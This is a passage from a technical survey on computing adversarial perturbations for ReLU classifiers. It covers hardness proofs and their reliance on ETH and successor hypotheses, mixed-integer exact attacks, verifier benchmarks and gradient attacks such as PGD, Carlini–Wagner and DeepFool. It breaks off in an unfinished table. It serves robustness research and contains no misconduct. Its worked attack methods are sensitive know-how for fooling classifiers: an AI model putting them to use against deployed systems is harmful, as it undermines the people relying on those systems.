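A linear classifier has only one linear region, and its minimal L∞ perturbation is the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. An exact attack on a network with k ReLUs solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs.

In input-convex networks, every weight after the first layer is at least 0. This makes it easy to find an input that lowers the score, using a linear program that replaces each ReLU with the conditions that its output is at least 0 and at least its input. These conditions also allow outputs larger than the ReLU's, but larger outputs can't lower the score, so the minimum stays the same. Raising the score remains NP-hard in L∞.

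For classifiers that are not ReLU networks, whether an attack is NP-hard can depend on how distance is measured. A degree-2 polynomial threshold classifier compares a quadratic function of the inputs with a threshold. Attacking it under L2 distance means maximizing a quadratic function over a ball, a standard problem with polynomial-time algorithms.

In L∞, the ball is a cube and the exact problem is NP-hard, because it includes Max-Cut. Each vertex i of a graph gets a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1, and the function to maximize is the sum of (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 over the edges. This function reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where it counts the edges between vertices at +1 and vertices at −1. Maximizing that count is Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) gave a polynomial-time attack for degree-2 classifiers in L∞, but it only guarantees a distance within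 some factor of the minimum, and that factor grows slowly with the number of inputs.

### Approximate attacks with a guarantee

Such guarantees are much harder to obtain for ReLU networks. An attack has ratio α if it always returns an adversarial example at a distance between d\*(x) and α × d\*(x). A certificate has ratio α if it always gives a safe radius between d\*(x)/α and d\*(x). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* states its L1 theorem for certificates. The theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

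The theorem also covers attacks, because dividing the distance an attack finds by its guaranteed ratio α gives a certified radius with the same ratio. Suppose a polynomial-time attack with a guaranteed ratio of 9 finds an adversarial example at distance 4.5. The minimal perturbation is then at least 4.5/9 = 0.5, so 0.5 is a certified radius. If no polynomial-time algorithm can certify radii with a ratio of 9, then no polynomial-time attack can guarantee that ratio.

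The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets from a given list that together contain all n elements. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this minimum to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP.

The network has one input u for each of the d sets, and the attack starts with every input at 0. The network first computes

t = ReLU(u − 1 + 1/d) − ReLU(1/d − u)

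for each set. This is positive only if u is greater than 1 − 1/d, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a set halfway. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values over all elements. ReLUs can compute both operations, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), for example. The output is positive exactly when the inputs above 1 − 1/d correspond to sets that cover every element. The L1 distance adds up the changes, so the minimal perturbation is 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover.

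For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}, the first two sets cover all four elements, so raising their inputs to just above 2/3 changes the label at an L1 distance of just over 4/3. Setting all three inputs to 1 also changes the label, at distance 3. It is always easy to find an adversarial example of this kind, but hard to find one that is nearly as close as possible. The proof does not work in L∞, where raising every input by the same amount gives no greater distance than raising one.

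The printed proof uses n slightly loosely. In set cover, n is the number of elements, but the network also needs units for the sets and for the maximum and minimum operations. If the number of sets is a power of the number of elements, the guaranteed ratio that the proof excludes may be only a fraction of the logarithm of the network's size. That ratio still grows without limit, so the proof excludes every constant ratio.

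A small change to Wurm's network rules out far larger ratios, and in L∞ too. The network's output M reaches m if a formula with m clauses has a solution and is otherwise at most m − 1, and the label changes at m − ½. The change is to add ReLU(x₁ − R) to M for some large number R. If the formula has a solution, there is still an adversarial example at L∞ distance ½ from the centre. If it has none, x₁ must be at least R + ½ to change the label, so the minimal perturbation is at least R. An attack with a guaranteed ratio below 2R would tell the two cases apart and so solve 3-SAT.

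R can be a million or even 2ⁿ, which takes only n + 1 bits to write down. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee any useful ratio for all ReLU networks with unrestricted inputs. The set cover proof is still useful because its inputs stay between 0 and 1 and its weights are small, as they are in many practical networks.

Gradient attacks try to raise the score of a wrong label. Froese and colleagues proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard, so guarantees about that score are also hard to obtain.

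Defenders often use the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. If the correct label leads by a score of 2 and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 40, no adversarial example is closer than 2/40 = 0.05. An overestimate still gives a valid certificate, but a weaker one. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, showed that good estimates are hard to guarantee too. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about d^(1−c) of the true value for any fixed c > 0, where d is the length of the network's description.

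None of these theorems covers heuristic attacks. A heuristic attack might find an adversarial example at distance 5 when the minimal perturbation is 4.9, and it might come that close on most inputs. Only measurements on actual networks can show how close such attacks usually come.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

All of these limits on algorithms depend on unproved assumptions, and some relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and that there is a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

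Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of these algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

ETH fails because the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough. But the exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. Using base-2 logarithms and leaving out the constant hidden in the O, it is still about 0.97n at a million variables. The running time is also far from polynomial, so refuting ETH this way does not settle whether P = NP.

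The table shows which results used ETH and what can replace it.

| Result | Original assumption | Possible assumption now |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time exact attack | P ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial-time L1 guarantee of about ln n | P ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| An L1 guarantee of about ln n takes exponential time in some power of n | ETH | Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| No good polynomial-time guarantee for Lipschitz constants | ETH | P ≠ NP |
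| No attack in f(d) × Nᶜ steps | FPT ≠ W[1] | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| No attack in N^o(d) steps | ETH | k × k Clique Hypothesis |

Jordan and Dimakis's theorem on Lipschitz constants needs only P ≠ NP, although they assumed ETH. Their proof relates the Lipschitz constant to the size of the largest independent set, which is a group of vertices in a graph with no edges between them, and they cited ETH as the reason this size is hard to approximate. Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating the size of the largest clique within a factor of n^(1−c) is NP-hard for every constant c above 0. Swapping edges and non-edges turns cliques into independent sets, so the same holds for independent sets.

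The new algorithms also removed the stated basis for two other results, though nobody has shown that either conclusion is false. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* strengthens its main theorem in Corollary 3.2, which rules out algorithms that take far fewer than 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues claim that searching every region is essentially the best possible attack, because N^o(d) steps would not be enough.

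### What other hypotheses restore

The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is weaker than ETH. It holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε above 0. An algorithm that takes 2^(L^0.99) steps would refute it, but the October algorithms do not reduce the exponent by a fixed power of L, so SH is still open.

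Brunner and colleagues show how to derive other lower bounds from SH. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a problem of size N ≈ (n + m)ᵇ, then under SH no algorithm solves that problem in 2^O(N^(1/b − ε)) steps.

Wurm's reduction gives such a bound for exact attacks. It produces a network with N = 4n + 2m + 1 units, which grows at most linearly in n + m, so b = 1. An exact attack that took only 2^(N^0.9) steps would solve 3-SAT in 2^O((n + m)^0.9) steps, which SH rules out. The same argument works with any constant c < 1 in place of 0.9. Trying every activation pattern takes up to about 2ᴺ linear programs, and under SH no exact attack can reduce that exponent from N to N^c. ETH would give a slightly stronger bound, which also excludes exponents such as N/log N.

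SH also restores Corollary 3.2, at least for a fixed ratio such as 0.99 ln n. The proof that set cover is hard to approximate is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT, so the resulting network's size is at most (n + m)ᵇ for some b. Under SH, for any c below 1/b, no attack or certificate can achieve that ratio in 2^(Nᶜ) steps. The corollary does not specify c, so its statement does not change, although the best possible c may be smaller.

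For networks with few inputs, the relevant assumption is FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes it as the counterpart of P ≠ NP for problems with a parameter such as d. Under this assumption, no algorithm can find a clique of size k among n vertices in F(k) × nᶜ steps with the same c for every k. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has shown the reverse, so FPT ≠ W[1] could hold even if ETH is false. It is enough to rule out attacks that take f(d) × Nᶜ steps, but not attacks that take N^√d steps, which would be much faster than searching every region.

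Ruling those out requires a stronger assumption. In the k × k Clique problem, the vertices form a k × k grid, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Szeider has hypothesised that this takes more than 2^o(k log k) steps, and Molter reports that this hypothesis rules out finding a clique of size k in F(k) × n^o(k) steps. The reduction by Froese and colleagues uses a number of inputs proportional to k, so the hypothesis restores their bound.

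SH gives nearly the same bound. The reduction divides a formula's m clauses into √m groups and creates a vertex for each way of satisfying all the clauses in a group. It connects two vertices from different groups if they agree on every variable they share. The formula has a solution exactly when the graph has a clique with one vertex from each group. Each group has at most 3√m variables, so the graph has about 2^(3√m) vertices, and the number of inputs to the corresponding network is proportional to √m. An attack that took N^(d^0.9) steps would solve the formula in about 2^O(m^0.95) steps, contradicting SH.

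### Whether the new algorithms speed up attacks

An attacker could use a fast algorithm for 3-SAT by translating the network into a formula, but this helps only if the translation keeps the number of variables small. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes how this can fail for graph problems whose solution has to be connected. A natural translation of a graph with n vertices uses on the order of n log n variables, and the extra log n factor cancels the gain from the faster algorithm.

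The translation is much less efficient for dense networks. Even with low-precision arithmetic, a direct translation needs variables for every weight. A layer with w inputs and w ReLUs has w² weights, so the new algorithms' running time would have an exponent close to w², while trying every activation pattern takes only 2^w linear programs. The translation is efficient if each unit has a small, fixed number of connections and each number has a fixed number of bits. For such networks, the October algorithms give an exact attack in 2^o(k) steps for k ReLUs.

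That improvement begins only with formulas too large for any computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proved running time just tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. On any real network, the algorithm would therefore be slower than existing attacks.

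Anthropic's algorithm has the same limitation. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated the formula size at which its proved running time beats those of the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version needs about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the improved version needs an estimated 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. Better constants alone would not fix this, because every algorithm with the same grid structure needs at least about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables before it gains anything.

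## Computing the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly

An exact attack on a ReLU network could solve one linear program for every activation pattern, but practical methods find the same answer while skipping nearly all of the patterns.

### A toy network

Take a network with two inputs and the output

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1,

whose label is "no" while f is negative and "yes" once f reaches 0. At x = (−0.1, −0.1) both ReLUs are off, so f is −1 and the label is "no". Each of the four patterns gives a linear program for the smallest L∞ distance at which the label changes.

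| ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₂) | f within the pattern | A nearest "yes" input | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | none | none |
| on | off | x₁ − 1 | (1, −0.1) | 1.1 |
| off | on | x₂ − 1 | (−0.1, 1) | 1.1 |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 |

The minimal perturbation d\*(x) is the smallest of these distances, 0.6.

With k ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ linear programs to solve. At a thousand per second, 30 ReLUs would take 12 days and 50 would take about 36,000 years. But only undecided ReLUs, those that might be either on or off within the search radius, add to the number of patterns. If m ReLUs are undecided, there are at most 2ᵐ patterns, however many ReLUs the network has in total. For example, within 0.05 of x, both inputs of the toy network stay negative, so both ReLUs are off and only one pattern is left.

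### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers have used such programs for decades in scheduling and logistics, and good solvers exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the whole attack into one such program. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. They add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

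y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u × a

y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is at least l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, the first requires z to be at least 0, and the third holds because z is at most u. So a indicates whether the ReLU is on, and y always equals ReLU(z).

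Linear equations given by the network's weights connect each layer's outputs to the next layer's inputs, and one more inequality makes a wrong label score higher than the correct one. For L∞, the solver minimises a single variable r, which must be at least the size of the change to each input coordinate. L1 needs one extra variable per coordinate, and L2 needs a solver that can minimise a quadratic function. None of the three norms adds binary variables.

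### Branch and bound

A solver first relaxes the program by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its minimum can't be larger than the true one, because every solution of the original program is still allowed. For an undecided ReLU, the relaxation allows any point (z, y) in the triangle between the graph of the ReLU and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

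Suppose a heuristic attack on the toy network has already found the adversarial example (0.9, 0.9), at distance 1. The nearest one is no further away, so each input lies between −1.1 and 0.9. The search then takes five steps:

1. With both ReLUs relaxed, the minimum is 0.11.
2. With the first ReLU fixed off, f cannot reach 0, because the second ReLU outputs at most 0.9. The solver drops this branch.
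3. With the first ReLU fixed on and the second relaxed, the minimum is 0.45.
4. With the first on and the second off, f again cannot reach 0.
5. With both on, the minimum is 0.6, at (0.5, 0.5). Nothing is relaxed any more, so this is the exact answer.

Here the search solves five linear programs, one more than trying every pattern would take, but it saves work on larger networks. If a network has 50 undecided ReLUs and the solver drops a branch after fixing 10 of them, it eliminates 2⁴⁰ patterns at once. It can also drop any branch whose relaxed minimum is larger than the distance to an adversarial example it already has.

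A good heuristic attack speeds up the exact one because it tightens l and u, which makes the relaxation more accurate. If the heuristic attack had found (0.6, 0.6), at distance 0.7, each input would lie between −0.8 and 0.6, and the first relaxed minimum would be 0.47 instead of 0.11.

### Bounding the neurons

In deeper layers, the solver has to compute l and u for every ReLU before it can start. The fastest way is interval arithmetic, which takes the largest and smallest value of each term in a weighted sum separately. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of how this makes the bounds too wide. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic puts the sum of these two expressions between −4 and 4, although it equals 2x₁ and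 so lies between −2 and 2. These errors grow from layer to layer.

Linear programs give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but take longer to solve. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic first, and solve linear programs only for the neurons that it can't show to be on or off. Once a ReLU is certain to be on or off, it needs no binary variable and no further tightening.

α,β-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, mostly avoids linear programs. Its basic method, CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper one runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, produces a linear function of the input that is never larger than the correct label's lead over a wrong one. The minimum of a linear function over an L∞ ball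 is easy to compute, and if it is positive for every wrong label, the network is robust. Because the function refers to the original inputs, it keeps track of the correlations that interval arithmetic loses.

The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to get the best bound. The β is a multiplier used to account for branches. In the branch where a ReLU's input z is at most 0, β × z is never positive if β ≥ 0, so adding it to the lead gives a sum no larger than the lead. Any lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on the lead in that branch, and the program adjusts β to make this bound as high as possible. All of this is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of branches at once.

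The drawback is high memory use. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They split the weights between two processors without changing the bounds, but found that the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

### The first exact error rates

Tjeng and colleagues applied their mixed-integer method to two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient-based heuristic attack that moves the input back within the allowed radius whenever it leaves.

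Every network in the main comparison was trained to be robust. Adversarial training uses the examples that PGD finds as training data. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the damage any attack could do. In the table, an image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it, either unchanged or after some change within ε. A range means that the solver reached its 1,200-second limit on some images.

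| Images and ε (L∞) | Training | ReLUs | Undecided, on average | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 46 s |
| Digits, 0.1 | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Digits, 0.1 | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
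| Digits, 0.1 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| Digits, 0.1 | Certified, another method | 500 | 298 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |
| Digits, 0.2 | Certified | 4,804 | 116 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | Certified | 48,064 | 576 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 99 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | Certified | 4,804 | 151 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
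| Digits, 0.4 | Certified | 4,804 | 173 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Certified | 6,244 | 371 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

For five of the networks, the method settled all 10,000 test images. A full run on one of the fastest networks took about 10 hours on eight ordinary processor cores. In the adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs, an average of 55 ReLUs were undecided, which allows 3.6 × 10¹⁶ patterns, but the hardest image needed only 103,481 linear programs. For most images, the solver never had to branch.

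The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of running time. The largest network, with over 100,000 ReLUs, took 15 seconds per image, while one with 500 took more than five minutes. The networks in the second and third rows have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long. It had more undecided ReLUs, and the bounds ruled out only about three of the nine wrong labels in advance, compared with between six and seven for the other network.

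The bounds also affected the running time more than any other part of the program. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair of bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the mean time on the second network rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes. Several earlier encodings had used such symmetric bounds.

These runs answered a yes-or-no question at a fixed ε. Repeating the question at different radii narrows down d\*(x), with each answer halving the remaining interval. The program can also minimise the distance directly. On small digit classifiers, this was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues. On the same networks, fast methods that only certify a safe radius gave radii less than half the true L∞ distance.

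PGD's estimate of the error was close to the exact value at small radii but further below it at large ones. On the networks with 4,804 ReLUs and certified training, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4, not counting images the networks misclassified without any perturbation. It mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD starts from a random point within the radius and succeeds only if the gradients lead to an adversarial example.

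The toy network shows the same effect. With ε = 0.7, PGD succeeds only if both coordinates of its starting point are positive, because a ReLU that is off has a gradient of 0 and PGD never changes its input. 18% of starting points succeed. With ε = 1.2, one positive coordinate is enough, and 71% succeed. An attacker can restart from other points, so a low success rate per start is only a small obstacle.

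### What complete verifiers can solve now

The annual competition for verifiers, VNN-COMP, shows how much these methods have progressed. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner, on some of the networks described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

| Task | Size of network | Inputs that can vary | Time limit | Solved |
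|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs | 5 | 116 s | 100% of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 128 ReLUs | 30 | 20 s | 100% of 1,080 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million weights | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% of 200 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million weights | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% of 200 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million weights | 1 to 150,528 | up to 20 min on average | 100% of 18 |

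Katz and colleagues tried to verify the collision avoidance networks in 2017, but some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. Three tools now solve each property in under two minutes. For the photograph tasks with 100 and 200 classes, the organisers removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, so a random image would be easier to verify. The VGG-16 result, which looks the most impressive, comes from only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel.

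One benchmark used the hardness proof itself to turn 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Half of the formulas had a solution. Three tools solved all 100, although trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps. These networks were therefore not hard for those tools, despite being instances of an NP-hard problem. A fourth tool, PyRAT, found all 50 solutions but proved only 9 of the other 50 formulas unsolvable.

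Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track in 2026. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The benchmarks' average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

The same competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries to prove robustness with α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. So most of the computation in a complete verifier goes into proving that no adversarial example exists, which an attacker doesn't need to do.

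### Time-outs

A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves open whether the image has an adversarial example. How often it times out depends on which images are tested. The competition's photograph benchmarks filter out easy cases, but Ladner and colleagues also report a run over complete test sets. It covered six image classifiers trained with recent certified-training methods, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%, and spent a total of 35 days on them.

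The share of images on which verification timed out varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks, enough to prevent some comparisons. For photographs at ε = 2/255, one network was provably robust on 66.0% of the images and verification timed out on 6.6%, so its true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version was provably robust on 60.3%, with timeouts on 14.3%, so its true figure is between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which of the two is more robust.

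### Rounding errors

The theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same input. A verifier also rounds when it computes its bounds, so if it calculates the correct label's smallest possible lead as 0.0000001, that number may be positive only because of rounding.

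In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two rankings, one strict and one that accepted violations within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The choice mattered most for NNV, a tool that reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties on the 100-class photographs. NNV came first in the strict ranking, but with the tolerance, 19 of its proofs counted as wrong and it came last. Rounding may not fully explain this, since one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Two tools also produced outright wrong proofs on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, where one certified 12 false properties and the other 18.

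With a tolerance, a proof and a counterexample can both be correct, because a network may be robust within ε but not within ε plus the tolerance. For 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample to stay exactly within the allowed inputs. If the network's output on a counterexample missed the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

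Rounding is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker whose example fails on the deployed system can perturb the input slightly more. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Networks that are easy to verify

Most of the large networks that verifiers handle well were trained in a way that made them easy to verify. Certified training pushes most ReLUs to stay on or off throughout the allowed radius, which is why only 2% of the ReLUs in the largest network of Tjeng and colleagues were undecided. It can also reduce accuracy. Of the six recent classifiers, the two for photographs at ε = 8/255 correctly classify less than 58% of unaltered images, while ordinary classifiers exceed 90% on the same data.

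Setting small weights to zero can reduce time-outs with almost no loss of accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake removed 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second layer of their slowest network, the one with 500 ReLUs. The share of time-outs fell from 16% to 3%, while the error without attack rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing what it computes. A ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 has the same value but contains two undecided ReLUs. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites networks with this aim, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of a benchmark of original and rewritten networks. nnenum solved only 11%, though it had solved every collision avoidance problem. Such rewriting would give a defender little protection, because the rewritten network has the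 same adversarial examples at the same distances. An attacker can find them on the original network and use them on the rewritten one.

NP-hardness therefore doesn't prevent even exact attacks on networks with a few hundred ReLUs, or on much larger ones trained to keep most ReLUs decided. To make exact attacks infeasible, a defender has to choose a network with many undecided ReLUs, and then usually cannot prove that it is robust.

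## Attacking approximately and measuring the loss

An attacker who doesn't need a proof can skip the bounds and the branching and follow the gradient. This takes far less computation than an exact attack, but it may return an adversarial example that is farther from the original input than necessary, or none. Researchers have measured this loss on small networks by comparing such attacks with exact ones.

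### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs a loss L, which is a number that rises as the network favours the correct label less. It starts at some point x₀ within ε of x and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sgn(∇L(xₜ))).

Each update has three steps:

1. One run of the network forwards and one backwards give the gradient ∇L, which is how fast the loss rises with each coordinate.
2. The attack moves each coordinate by the step size α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. A coordinate with gradient 0 stays where it is.
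3. The projection Π moves any coordinate that is now more than ε from its value in x back to the nearest allowed value.

The attack uses only the signs of the gradient because the L∞ bound limits each coordinate separately. If the loss were linear, moving every coordinate by the full α in the direction that increases the loss would raise it more than any other step of that size.

In the toy network of the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 can serve as the loss. Suppose x = (−0.1, −0.1), ε = 0.7 and α = 0.1, and PGD starts at (0.1, 0.2). Both partial derivatives are 1, so each step adds 0.1 to both coordinates. After four steps the input is (0.5, 0.6), where f is 0.1 and the label is "yes". A fifth step would reach (0.6, 0.7), which the projection would move back to (0.6, 0.6). The adversarial example at (0.5, 0.6) is at distance 0.7 from x, although the nearest is at 0.6, because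 PGD searches for any adversarial example within ε rather than the closest one.

The success of PGD depends on its step size. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, PGD can cross the whole allowed range in eight steps, but it can jump back and forth over a small target. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks on the same networks, and none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

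A single run can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss, so attackers usually restart from other random points within ε and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

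### When the gradient is zero

PGD can get stuck where ReLUs are off and the gradient is 0, so only about 18% of random starts succeed on the toy network at ε = 0.7. But with 20 restarts, it finds an adversarial example 98% of the time.

Restarts help much less when many ReLUs have to be on at once. Suppose the network has 20 inputs instead of two, all starting at −0.1, and the label changes when the sum of the 20 ReLUs reaches 10. Within 0.7 of x, each ReLU can output at most 0.6, so at least 17 of them must be on. Only about one random start in 7,500 turns on that many. But raising every input by 0.11 turns on all 20, and from there PGD succeeds immediately.

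A trained network rarely has all its ReLUs off, but its gradients can also vanish through rounding. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that when training continued long past the best test performance, inputs far from the decision boundary increasingly had gradients that rounded to 0. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If that label's score is 110 above the next highest, the probability of a wrong label is about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for a 32-bit number, so the gradient rounds to 0. An attack can avoid this by computing its loss directly from the scores.

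The choice of loss may explain one of the largest differences that Cinà and colleagues found. Two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reached 97% and 39% on the same large photograph classifiers in L∞, where 100% means matching the best attack on every image. The implementation that reached 97% used a loss based on scores, and the other used cross-entropy.

### Searching for the nearest example

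Like an exact solver, PGD can also be run at different radii to estimate the minimal perturbation. Other attacks minimise the size of the perturbation directly.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises

distance(x, x′) + c × g(x′),

where g is the amount by which the target label's score trails the highest other score, or 0 if it doesn't trail. The constant c sets the price of not yet having changed the label. In the toy network, take the squared L2 distance and start where both ReLUs are on. With c = 1, the minimum is at (0.4, 0.4), where the label is still "no". From c = 1.2 upwards, it is at (0.5, 0.5), the nearest adversarial example. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the closest example it finds.

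*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current input, jumps to where the label would change if that were true, and repeats until the label changes. If the correct label leads by m and the lead has gradient w, the jump has L2 length m/‖w‖. In the toy network, f is −0.7 at (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient is (1, 1), so one jump reaches (0.45, 0.55), where f is 0. That point is at L2 distance 0.851 from x, while the minimum is 0.849. DeepFool needs few steps because a ReLU network is linear within each region, but a jump that crosses into other regions can land at a poor point.

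### The UG100 measurements

Marro and Lombardi measured how close such attacks come to MIPVerify, the exact mixed-integer attack of Tjeng and colleagues, and published the results as a dataset called UG100. They used 2,241 digits from MNIST and 2,269 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each image set they trained nine networks, combining three architectures with three training methods: ordinary, adversarial, and adversarial with extra measures to make the network easier to verify. The networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

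They ran seven heuristic attacks on each input and kept the adversarial example closest to it in L∞ distance. The "strong" settings used thousands of steps per attack, while the "balanced" settings typically used 100 or 200.

| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
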